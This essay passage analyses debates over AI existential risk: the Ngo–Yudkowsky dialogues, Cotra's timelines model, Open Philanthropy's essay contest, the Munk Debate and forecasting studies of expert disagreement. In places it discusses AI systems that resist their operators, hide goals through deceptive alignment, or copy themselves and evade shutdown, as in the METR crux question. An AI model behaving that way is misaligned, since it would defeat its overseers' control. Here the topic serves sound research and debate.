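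Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY", his warmest response in these logs to anyone's restatement of his view. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept the argument too and disagree only about whether the world needs lasers. He thought Ngo hoped to get enough useful work out of systems more like GPT-3 or AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

### What counts as evidence for a deep theory

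Ngo and Yudkowsky began their third session with a parallel that Ngo had drawn between consequentialism and recursive self-improvement. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had put too much trust in recursive self-improvement in 2008. He considered the idea powerful, but deep learning had since made AI much more capable without it. He suspected that consequentialism would turn out the same way, correct in the extreme case but less important than expected in the years leading up to it.

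Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He compared himself to someone who warns a new company that its app will crash when a million people use it, but the company fails earlier because it can't hire programmers. In his analogy, the warning was a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the warning depends on the unstated premise that nothing else will happen first to make it irrelevant, and that the argument is wrong once this premise is included. "Sure," said Yudkowsky, adding that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. This was a real concession, because his 2021 case for doom needs a premise of the same kind. He preferred to say that a surprise might save the world but that nobody should count on a particular one.

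Ngo then asked for evidence in the form of successful predictions people had made with expected utility, the theory behind Yudkowsky's talk of consequentialism. In this theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky replied that if you train blobs of protein to run around the savannah, they also go to the moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions made beforehand.

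Yudkowsky thought advance predictions were the wrong thing to demand of expected utility theory. Evolutionary psychology, he said, predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic who is told that this means orgasms will object that everybody knew that already, but it is still a prediction, because without evolution animals would have no reason to want sex more than they want to roll down hills. Expected utility likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. Nobody can predict these facts in advance because everybody has always known them.

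Ngo answered that clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they had already seen, and that science guards against this by asking for predictions in advance. He called the lack of them a large warning sign, and said Yudkowsky was both speeding past it and denying that it was one. He also expected a deep theory to shed light in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem (roughly, that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve). Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, but he thought that would be too easy. He said that only two general optimizers, natural selection and human beings, had ever been available to study, and he saw no reason to ignore what they suggested just because he had learned about them first. He compared this to being lost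 in a forest without a map, where one should still try to work out which way is north.

Yudkowsky is right that a known fact can be evidence for a theory, but it favours that theory over its rivals only if they predicted it less strongly. Ngo would also expect that "people want some things more than others". The disputed prediction was about AI systems somewhat better than humans at research, and neither man had data on such systems.

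After MIRI published the log, readers tried to supply what Ngo had asked for. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a test on bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back, and doing both at once wastes energy. If bacteria use their resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients have a higher value than its products. Where a cell breaks this rule, biologists should find that the apparent waste does something useful. If they look and find nothing, that counts heavily against the theory. Ngo called this a very useful example and thought collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to bring his side and Yudkowsky's closer together. A success would show that evolution makes cells efficient, but that alone would not show that an AI trained to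 do science will resist its operators.

Yudkowsky joined the same discussion and said that Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, which astronomers could use to find Neptune. Yudkowsky thought probability theory was more like arithmetic, so Ngo should ask whether a particular thing in the world was close enough to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few artificial cases. For him, hearing Yudkowsky say that a known fact followed from consequentialism was much like hearing the investor George Soros say that it followed from his theory of reflexivity. Ngo wanted predictions for the same reason that people ask for bets, to tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor.

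### Knowledge that would not transfer

Yudkowsky thought Ngo did not see consequentialism everywhere because people learned his principles as formulas, without recognising where they applied. He compared this with the physicist Richard Feynman's anecdote about students who had memorised that light reflecting off "a medium with an index" becomes polarised but did not realise that this applied to the sea outside. When Yudkowsky talked someone out of one design for a perpetual motion machine, they invented a more complicated one. He believed that people could learn to see consequentialism everywhere through exercises, such as repeatedly designing an AI that lets you switch it off and finding out why each design fails, but he did not know which exercises to set. He said more than once that he had failed to explain this to others.

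Yudkowsky may well have a skill of this kind. Wentworth thought so, and said he relied on the same skill and could not teach it quickly either. But a person who merely feels certain would explain other people's disagreement the same way. Ngo made this point to a commenter who had argued that somebody with a good record should trust their own intuitions. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his, but was asking what outside observers should believe when they don't have time to acquire those intuitions.

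Yudkowsky also withheld part of his case, so readers of the logs cannot check that part. On 25 September Ngo wrote up his views and suggested that Yudkowsky was extrapolating from the difference between chimpanzees and humans without a detailed account of its causes. Yudkowsky answered in the margin that he was never confident without such an account. He would not list the abilities that GPT-like systems still lacked, because a correct list would help people build AGI and he did not want to win the argument with a convincing but wrong one. Ngo apologised for the inference and asked how they could make progress under that restriction.

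### Shah and the generalisation of ability

These arguments relied on a claim that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning that in situations unlike its training, its skills will keep working but its good behaviour may not. Yudkowsky's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection optimised people for leaving descendants, and the abilities this produced work far outside the savannah, but few people have the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible.

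Ngo had run into this in the first session, when he suggested that an AI rewarded for obedience might develop an urge to obey about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise genetic fitness. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have given them that goal. This is a good reply, since an AI trained on human writing would very probably have a concept of obedience. Yudkowsky granted that training a neural network differs from natural selection, but still expected that optimising hard for one thing would produce an AI that wants whatever happened to accompany that thing during training.

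Rohin Shah took up this claim with Yudkowsky later that autumn. In a summary of the Ngo debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*, he had restated Yudkowsky's argument roughly as follows. Somebody will eventually build AGI, and either it destroys the world or someone uses it to stop others from destroying it. Both outcomes require plans that work on a very large scale, so the AI must be able to foresee obstacles and find ways around them. Training selects for this ability but does not determine what goals the plans serve. An AI can reach most goals more easily if it survives and gains power, so the default result is a catastrophe.

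Yudkowsky objected when Shah called this his main argument. He said that he had been answering Ngo's particular questions and would have answered other people's questions differently. He had complained about Ngo's summaries for the same reason, and in November he added a note to the start of the first log asking readers to write "Eliezer replied that" in place of "Eliezer's main reply is". He said he talked at length about consequentialism only because people kept getting stuck on it. He suggested that others kept exaggerating its importance because doing so made him look obsessed with an odd idea and let them think they understood the disagreement.

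In correcting Ngo, Yudkowsky repeatedly changed "will" and "can't" to "by default" and "I don't currently see how to". He thought safe AI was possible, and said that anyone could build it with a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The corrected claim is about how much time people will have and how competent they will be, and Ngo's opinion on those questions was as good as his.

### What moved

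Few probabilities appear in the logs. When Ngo asked for the chance that a "miracle" would save the world, Yudkowsky thought such numbers unhelpful and said he would probably not publish one if he had it. When pressed, he said it was less than 10 percent. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean something with a negligible chance, but Yudkowsky used it for any lucky surprise worth preparing for. After learning this, Ngo said he was much less sure how far they disagreed. At the end of the third session he wrote, "I haven't yet changed my mind much". He expected to shift after thinking it over, though probably not most of the way.

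Yudkowsky's clearest change of opinion was about chips. He had argued that banning dangerous AI would take something like the international effort of a world war, and dismissed the idea that it would be about as easy as banning chemical weapons. Carl Shulman pointed out that the whole world relies on one supply chain for advanced chips, which depends on a single maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky said that he had updated somewhat, and that controlling AI chips might need only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War instead of the Second. The two then agreed that if ASML vanished, the world could probably not replace it in two years but could in ten.

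Shah changed his mind a little too. He thought Yudkowsky's point about regulation was fair, and it moved him somewhat towards expecting fewer useful AI products before the dangerous ones. Ngo did not find the same argument compelling.

They made more progress on identifying where they disagreed. Yudkowsky's test for a powerful AI was whether it could make two strawberries identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, and put them on a plate. He thought the first system able to do this could also end the world. Ngo called the test a pretty reasonable bar. Yudkowsky also said it might be a crux for him whether designing nanotechnology takes a different kind of thinking from predicting how proteins fold, since if it doesn't, a successor to AlphaFold could design it safely. Soares proposed that the real question was whether there would be a long period when AI was useful enough to learn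 from but too limited to take over. Ngo agreed that much of his hope rested on such a period.

But when Soares said that Yudkowsky seemed confident there would be no such period, Yudkowsky answered that his view allowed it and he would have no right to complain if it happened. In a note two months later, he said he had understated his confidence, and five years of AI greatly increasing economic output would be a very pleasant surprise. He still knew of no single principle that ruled it out. So even on the question that best described their disagreement, a result in Ngo's favour would not have refuted Yudkowsky's view. Ngo was uncertain what would resolve the matter and planned to write longer essays.

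An informed reader could learn a lot about Yudkowsky's views from the logs, and could see that some common objections are weaker than they look, such as the idea that a planner is safe because it only writes plans. It was much harder to judge who was right about how difficult alignment is. One reader found the third session frustrating because Ngo and Yudkowsky never established how much humanity's chances depend on the technology and wealth that safe AI might bring first. Others disagreed about whether Ngo's demand for predictions was reasonable. Readers who already understood Yudkowsky's point thought he had explained it about as well as anyone could, and the rest had to decide how much to trust him.

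## Two disputes put to judges, an essay contest and an audience vote

Apart from one small survey, nobody counted which side readers of the 2021 conversations thought was right. In 2023, two groups formally judged similar questions. Staff at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) awarded prizes for essays that might change their minds about how soon AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. An audience in Toronto voted on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, before and after hearing four scientists debate it.

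### Forecasting AI from biology

The foundation's best-known work on AI timelines was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra shared in September 2020. She tried to estimate when transformative AI would be built, defining it as software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, or roughly a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. Her method compares two amounts of computing power. The amount needed to train such a system should fall as researchers find more efficient methods, while the amount somebody can afford should rise as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the two meet.

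Nobody knew how much computing power the training would take, so Cotra used six estimates, most of them based on biology. A reader quoted them in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), as the number of arithmetic operations needed with 2020 methods. The lowest, about 10²⁸, starts from the computation one human brain does in a lifetime. The highest, about 10⁴¹, starts from the computation all animal brains did over the course of evolution. Another uses the size of the human genome, and the remaining three depend on the length of the tasks a neural network has to learn from.

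Cotra assumed that better methods would halve each computing requirement every two to three and a half years until no further improvement was possible. One of the middle estimates starts at about 3 × 10³⁴ operations and can fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. At one halving every two years, it reaches its minimum in about 2040. After that, only cheaper chips and bigger budgets bring the date closer.

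The six estimates are so far apart that the answer depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. If affordable computing power doubled every year, it would take 43 years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest. Cotra's model gave a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2032, 50 percent by 2053 and 78 percent by 2100. People usually quote her own median, which was 2050.

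The method assumes that human inventions and their natural counterparts differ in efficiency by roughly the same factor across fields. In the 2025 discussion, a researcher whose group had received Open Philanthropy funding defended the method as a bad way to predict timelines, but better than all the others. The researcher was uneasy about the assumption, which rested on an eight-page document, and wanted someone to repeat the comparison with the machines of 1950 and 2000 to see whether the factor was still constant.

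Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that engineers do not build things the way evolution does, so the computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. He later said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

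Holden Karnofsky answered later that month that the estimates were useful for putting bounds on the date, and that Yudkowsky was criticising them as if they were meant to pinpoint it. Karnofsky's reading fits the model, which spread two thirds of its probability over nearly seventy years. But Yudkowsky also objected to the influence of the median. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that decisions about MIRI's funding would rest on roughly these premises.

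Cotra herself moved towards earlier dates. In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040, and by mid-2025 she gave even odds to a weaker milestone by 2031 or 2032. Her original model had given about 10 percent for those years. Going from 10 to 50 percent takes just over three bits of evidence, a large shift in the direction Yudkowsky recommended, although the change of milestone exaggerates it. It is hard to know how much of the shift came from his argument and how much from the AI systems that companies released in the meantime.

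Daniel Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but he thought she had greatly overestimated the computing power that training would take. Using her method with different inputs, he arrived at a date around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method could give either 2028 or 2050, people might as well admit that they started from an intuition and then looked for inputs to match. His objection has some force, since estimates that span thirteen orders of magnitude leave plenty of room for choice. But the method did let Kokotajlo and Cotra identify the quantity they disagreed about, whereas Yudkowsky and Ngo never had a number like that to argue over.

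### The essay contest

In March 2023 the foundation invited challenges to its views and gave entrants a choice of two questions (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The first was how likely it was that somebody would develop AGI by the start of 2043. AGI here meant AI that people could quickly train to do almost any valuable job for about what a human would cost. The second was how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of an AGI, if one existed by 2070.

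The judges were staff, whose names the foundation kept secret so that entrants could not write for one person's tastes. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs about these questions, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts behind them. Before the contest, the judges' probabilities ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043 and from about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe.

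In the comments under *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel of judges because the foundation had strong and unusual views about AI. Jason Schukraft, who announced the contest, answered that groupthink worried him too. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook, and he admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different outlook because they were less familiar with that person's way of writing and arguing. The foundation had considered outside judges and decided against them. Another reader agreed with that decision, since an outside judge would reward whatever convinced that judge, and the foundation wanted to know what convinced its own staff.

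Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries and six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The two first prizes were $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that financial markets were not expecting AGI, safe or dangerous, within thirty years. They reasoned that investors who expected to be far richer or dead soon would save less, which should raise interest rates, and rates were not high enough to suggest this. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden version of the gap between abilities and good behaviour that Yudkowsky had predicted to Ngo.

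David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 each. Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only to hide other goals, below 1 percent by default. Freitas-Groff used classes of comparable events to find a starting estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that an AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates won the same amount for an essay on how uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe should affect the estimate of the total risk.

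Bates's result depended on how he averaged people's estimates. If one person puts a risk at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent. Bates used a different average, which for two people means multiplying their odds together and taking the square root. That gives odds of about 1 to 10, or 9 percent. Some readers thought the ordinary average, 9.7 percent on his data, was right for the contest's question. Others replied that averages of odds have the better record in forecasting.

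Outside the contest, the foundation gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI, and it also came from the sceptical side.

Readers asked how much the winners had changed the judges' minds. "I wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton," Schukraft replied. He said the foundation had wanted the best challenges to its outlook, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than its staff. He also thought that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. He published no new probabilities and did not say which arguments in each essay the judges had liked. One blogger, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates when it first appeared but had not thought to enter it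 in the contest, complained that nobody could learn much from such a verdict.

### Did the panel reward the wrong side?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the foundation had "predictably" given all the contest money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, although reality lay in the other direction. He compared the winners to critics who complain that the country needs two Stalins. He repeated the charge in *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026) as evidence that groups of judges tend to make the same mistakes.

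Some details in the later version are wrong. Yudkowsky dated the contest to 2022, but it ran from March to September 2023. He may have been thinking of a similar competition announced in 2022 by the Future Fund, a charity that has since closed. He put the prizes at $50,000, but that was the value of each first prize, and the total was $225,000. The total also appears in the grant record, Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

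He also gave the foundation's estimates as 2050 for AGI and 5 percent for catastrophe. The date is fair, since no judge gave AGI by 2043 more than a 45 percent chance, which puts all their median dates after 2043. But 5 percent was the lowest of the judges' estimates for catastrophe, and the highest was 50 percent.

Yudkowsky was right about which way the winners argued, since no prize went to an essay arguing for earlier AGI or greater danger. Five of the six winning essays were about risk. The sixth, on interest rates, was about timelines, and strictly speaking it shows only that either investors are wrong or AGI is not close.

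Sceptics won all six prizes, but without knowing what share of the serious contenders were sceptics, nobody can tell whether the panel was biased. At least one unsuccessful entry argued the other way, using Cotra's own framework to support earlier dates, and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under the tag *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* include several with titles such as "Pessimism about AI Safety". Suppose half the serious contenders had argued that AI was nearer or more dangerous than the foundation thought, and the judges ignored which way an essay argued. Sceptics would then win all six prizes one time in 64. If three quarters of the contenders were sceptics, they would do so about 18 percent of the time.

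The scoring may also have favoured sceptics without any bias about the truth. The rules rewarded changes of mind, and the foundation's staff had spent years reading and writing arguments that AI is dangerous, so a strong essay on that side would have told them little that was new. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who thinks the staff had heard the argument for shorter timelines and failed to see that it was correct. Such a panel would also have found the argument familiar and given it no prize.

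His main example is an essay. He wrote that it had explained in advance why the 2050 estimate was wrong, and that the community could not recognise it as correct. It appears to be his own essay of December 2021, and the judges never considered it because the contest accepted only work published from 23 September 2022 onwards. He also called the awards predictable more than two years after the foundation made them, so the claim counts for less than a forecast from early 2023 would have.

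People at or near the foundation mostly answered his wider accusation, that long timelines and low estimates of risk had controlled how it spent its money. The researcher who defended Cotra's method agreed that the foundation's median timeline in about 2020 could fairly be put at some thirty years, and its estimate of the chance of ruin at 10 percent. But several people said that its grants went mainly to work that would matter if AI came sooner and was more dangerous, because money could do the most good there. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he would have given the problem lower priority if he had thought the chance of AGI within twenty years was below 10 percent. Tom Davidson's model at the foundation implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. Someone who did much of its engineering said it was working by December 2021, although the report came out after ChatGPT.

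Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford, and two of them replied under the copy of his post on their own forum. William MacAskill admitted he had been wrong about timelines but said others had not. Toby Ord had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to draw their forecasts for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also replied, saw the foundation's reports as honest attempts to reason in public, which helped others argue with them. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but thought they had not realized it was hard to keep their beliefs free of what pleases funders and friends.

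These replies are fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not simply bet on 2050, but not that its judges could recognise the better argument in 2023. Nobody can yet mark the essays, because the start of 2043 is more than sixteen years away. Matthew Barnett argued in the same discussion that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, because growth of 20 or 30 percent a year is an extreme standard. His own median was 2045. Another commenter inferred from a bet and a tweet that Yudkowsky's median for AI killing everyone was between 2028 and 2030. On that reading, Yudkowsky's forecast will be more accurate than Cotra's if AI capable of killing everyone arrives before 2037, which the commenter thought 55 percent likely.

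### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The audience heard both sides, whereas the essay contest's judges did not have to hear anyone answer the essays they read. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open, followed by rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

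Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Karl von Wendt, a writer who supported the motion, reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The video of the debate gives a final result of 61 to 39, but the organisers later published 64 to 36.

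By the usual rule for such events, the side that gains support wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won although nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. A fall from 67 to 64 percent is a change of about a fifth of a bit, and it may not have happened at all. If 500 people had answered the email and were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about four points either way. People who answer such emails may also differ from those who don't. However, von Wendt counted the raised hands visible in the video of an informal vote and found almost a tie, which would mean a much bigger swing to LeCun and Mitchell.

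It is also unclear what people were voting on. A viewer who agreed with the motion complained that the speakers kept arguing about different questions. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that someone would solve it. The viewer compared this to asking whether fire threatens a city. A resident can say that it hardly ever does, because there is a fire brigade, but the fire chief needs to believe that it does.

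The speakers also spent a lot of time on whether language models would lead to superhuman AI and how soon, though the motion sets no date and covers every kind of AI research. The viewer pointed out that if astronomers found a large meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. At other times the speakers discussed which policies would be wise, or whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI does now. Someone could agree with Mitchell that it is a distraction and still think the motion true.

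LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. LeCun thought human-level AI was possible within decades, though not through language models, and that people would keep it under control. Mitchell thought AI would remain below the human level for a long time. If LeCun was right about the pace, Mitchell's main reason for opposing the motion was wrong, but a vote against the motion counted for both.

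Even careful listeners misheard important claims. Von Wendt's summary at first gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote to correct him, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

Von Wendt thought Bengio and Tegmark had much stronger arguments. He blamed the result on their failure to address familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology. He also suspected that Mitchell's blunt dismissals had made LeCun look like the moderate. One of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, because the other two had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with. Open Philanthropy's contest rewarded changes of mind, and by that standard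 Bengio did best with this reader.

### What the judges could detect

Open Philanthropy's judges were well placed to notice an argument that was new to them or that clarified an old dispute, because they knew the field and had about four months between the deadline and the announcement. The rules even allowed for an essay that identified a crux without changing any probabilities. But Schukraft did not report any crux that the essays had identified, and he made clear that the judges' own probabilities had hardly moved. He had admitted that the panel could miss good arguments in an unfamiliar style, and the procedure did not require it to look for the best reply to an essay.

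The Toronto audience could hear a claim and its rebuttal within minutes, and could judge how well each speaker handled a challenge. It could not check technical claims, and it is doubtful that many listeners noticed when the question changed. Their ballots recorded only yes or no, so the vote could not show whether anyone had found a crux. The totals would also have stayed the same if equal numbers of supporters and opponents had swapped sides.

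An outsider could not rely on either verdict to learn which side was right, because nobody knew how often either group of judges made mistakes. The organisers could have tested the judges on a few questions whose answers were known, but not to the judges, and counted how often they chose correctly. For example, a panel could read two old essays that made opposite forecasts about an obscure technology. A good score would not prove that the same people can judge arguments about AGI, but a score no better than chance would be a strong reason to ignore their verdict.

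## A controlled study of experts and forecasters arguing about AI risk

Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political questions that resolved within about two years, so they have a measured record, unlike the essay contest's judges and the Toronto audience. In 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made them famous, and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute invited 80 of them to argue with 89 experts about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages over four months. The organisers gave rewards both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

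The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. The two extinction estimates are about three bits of evidence apart, slightly closer than Hanson's and Yudkowsky's estimates were in 2008. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either group's estimates much. The experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every other cause of extinction, though the difference was largest for AI.

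Critics offered plausible explanations for the lack of agreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, thought people argued less as the months went by.

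### Twenty-two people for eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute tested these explanations in a smaller study. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle on questions and methods beforehand and work through them together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who reported the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited eleven people for each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the "concerned" side, the researchers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, to recommend some, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

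All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the pair had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Between calls they argued on a private forum, where moderators opened new threads and occasionally stepped in when an exchange became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned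 participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. In log odds, the gap shrank from about 8.4 bits to 7.7, though the debate probably didn't cause all of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, one had moved some probability to an AI takeover short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. The researchers had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so they could not separate the effect of the debate from the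 effect of the news.

To test if the two sides disagreed only about whether a few people would survive in remote places, the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant put the probability at 32 percent and the median sceptic at 1 percent, which is closer but still far apart.

### Stating the other side's case

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical and that people would have time to intervene. Sceptics correctly reported that the other side thought progress was fast, alignment was hard and companies had reasons to be careless. Sceptics also understood instrumental convergence, the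 idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

Each group's summaries of the other side's arguments left out one point, and both omissions turned out to be close to the centre of the dispute. The concerned group did not list separately the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for an AI able to wipe out humanity, even if one comes eventually. The sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that humanity's *survival* would need many things to go right, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study noticed.

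Rosenberg and colleagues never asked participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it had not. They call their evidence against misunderstanding moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, since someone can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why the opponent finds them convincing. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, answered a similar objection in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said he had seen no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000.

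### Measuring a crux

The researchers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. They turned 33 of these into questions that took each participant about ten minutes to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

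A concerned participant whom the researchers call Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent. One question asked whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda) would say by 2030 that their own estimate had halved. Riley thought this 20 percent likely and would drop to 15 percent if it happened. Otherwise Riley would have to rise to about 33.8 percent, because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average the present one (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 33.8 ≈ 30). Riley therefore expects to move 6 points on average, given a 20 percent chance of falling 15 points and an 80 percent chance of rising nearly 4.

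An oracle that announced whether the catastrophe would happen would move Riley's forecast 42 points on average, and this crux would move it a seventh as far. The researchers used a logarithmic scale instead of simple averages, partly so that changes among very small probabilities would count. On that scale, a movement half as large counts roughly a quarter as much, and Riley's crux is worth 2.4 percent of the oracle. The cruxes explained so little partly because of this scale.

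A question that changes one person's estimate may not bring two people closer, so the researchers also measured how much each question would change the gap in every possible pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Their main example pairs Blake, a sceptic at 0.20 percent, with Yael, at 22.9 percent. The question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down "in the wild". Yael gave this a 31.5 percent chance and would move from 22.9 percent to 30.5 percent on a yes, or to 19.4 percent on a no. Blake gave it a 15 percent chance and would hardly move either way.

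They would therefore be about 30 points apart if METR made the finding and about 19 points apart if it didn't. The researchers combined the two forecasts of the finding using the method from Bates's prize essay, which gives a probability of 22 percent. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the original 22.7. The published reduction is slightly larger, at 1.2 points or 5.35 percent of the gap, because the researchers also measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

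Whether METR would find the dangerous abilities was the best question they found for bringing the two sides together, because the answer is probably no, which would reassure Yael. If METR did find them, Yael and Blake would end up further apart.

### The strongest cruxes

The table lists some of the strongest questions. The middle columns show how much the median member of each group would learn, as a share of what they would learn from an oracle. The last column shows the expected effect on the gap for the median pair.

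| Will this happen by 2030? | Concerned | Sceptical | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% | widens it by 10.3% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% | narrows it by 2.1% |
| METR finds that AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | narrows it by 5.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | narrows it by 0.6% |
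| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | none |

The METR question was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and careful versions together. The next best question led for only seven pairs. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. A finding by METR would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, but that sceptic gave such a finding only a 1 percent chance and so expected to learn little from waiting for it.

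A sceptic who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of later putting the risk at 1 percent should already put it at 0.2 percent or more. Someone at 0.1 percent therefore cannot consistently give that move a 20 percent chance. For this reason, no list of questions could have been expected to produce a large convergence from the sceptics' side, though a surprise could still produce one.

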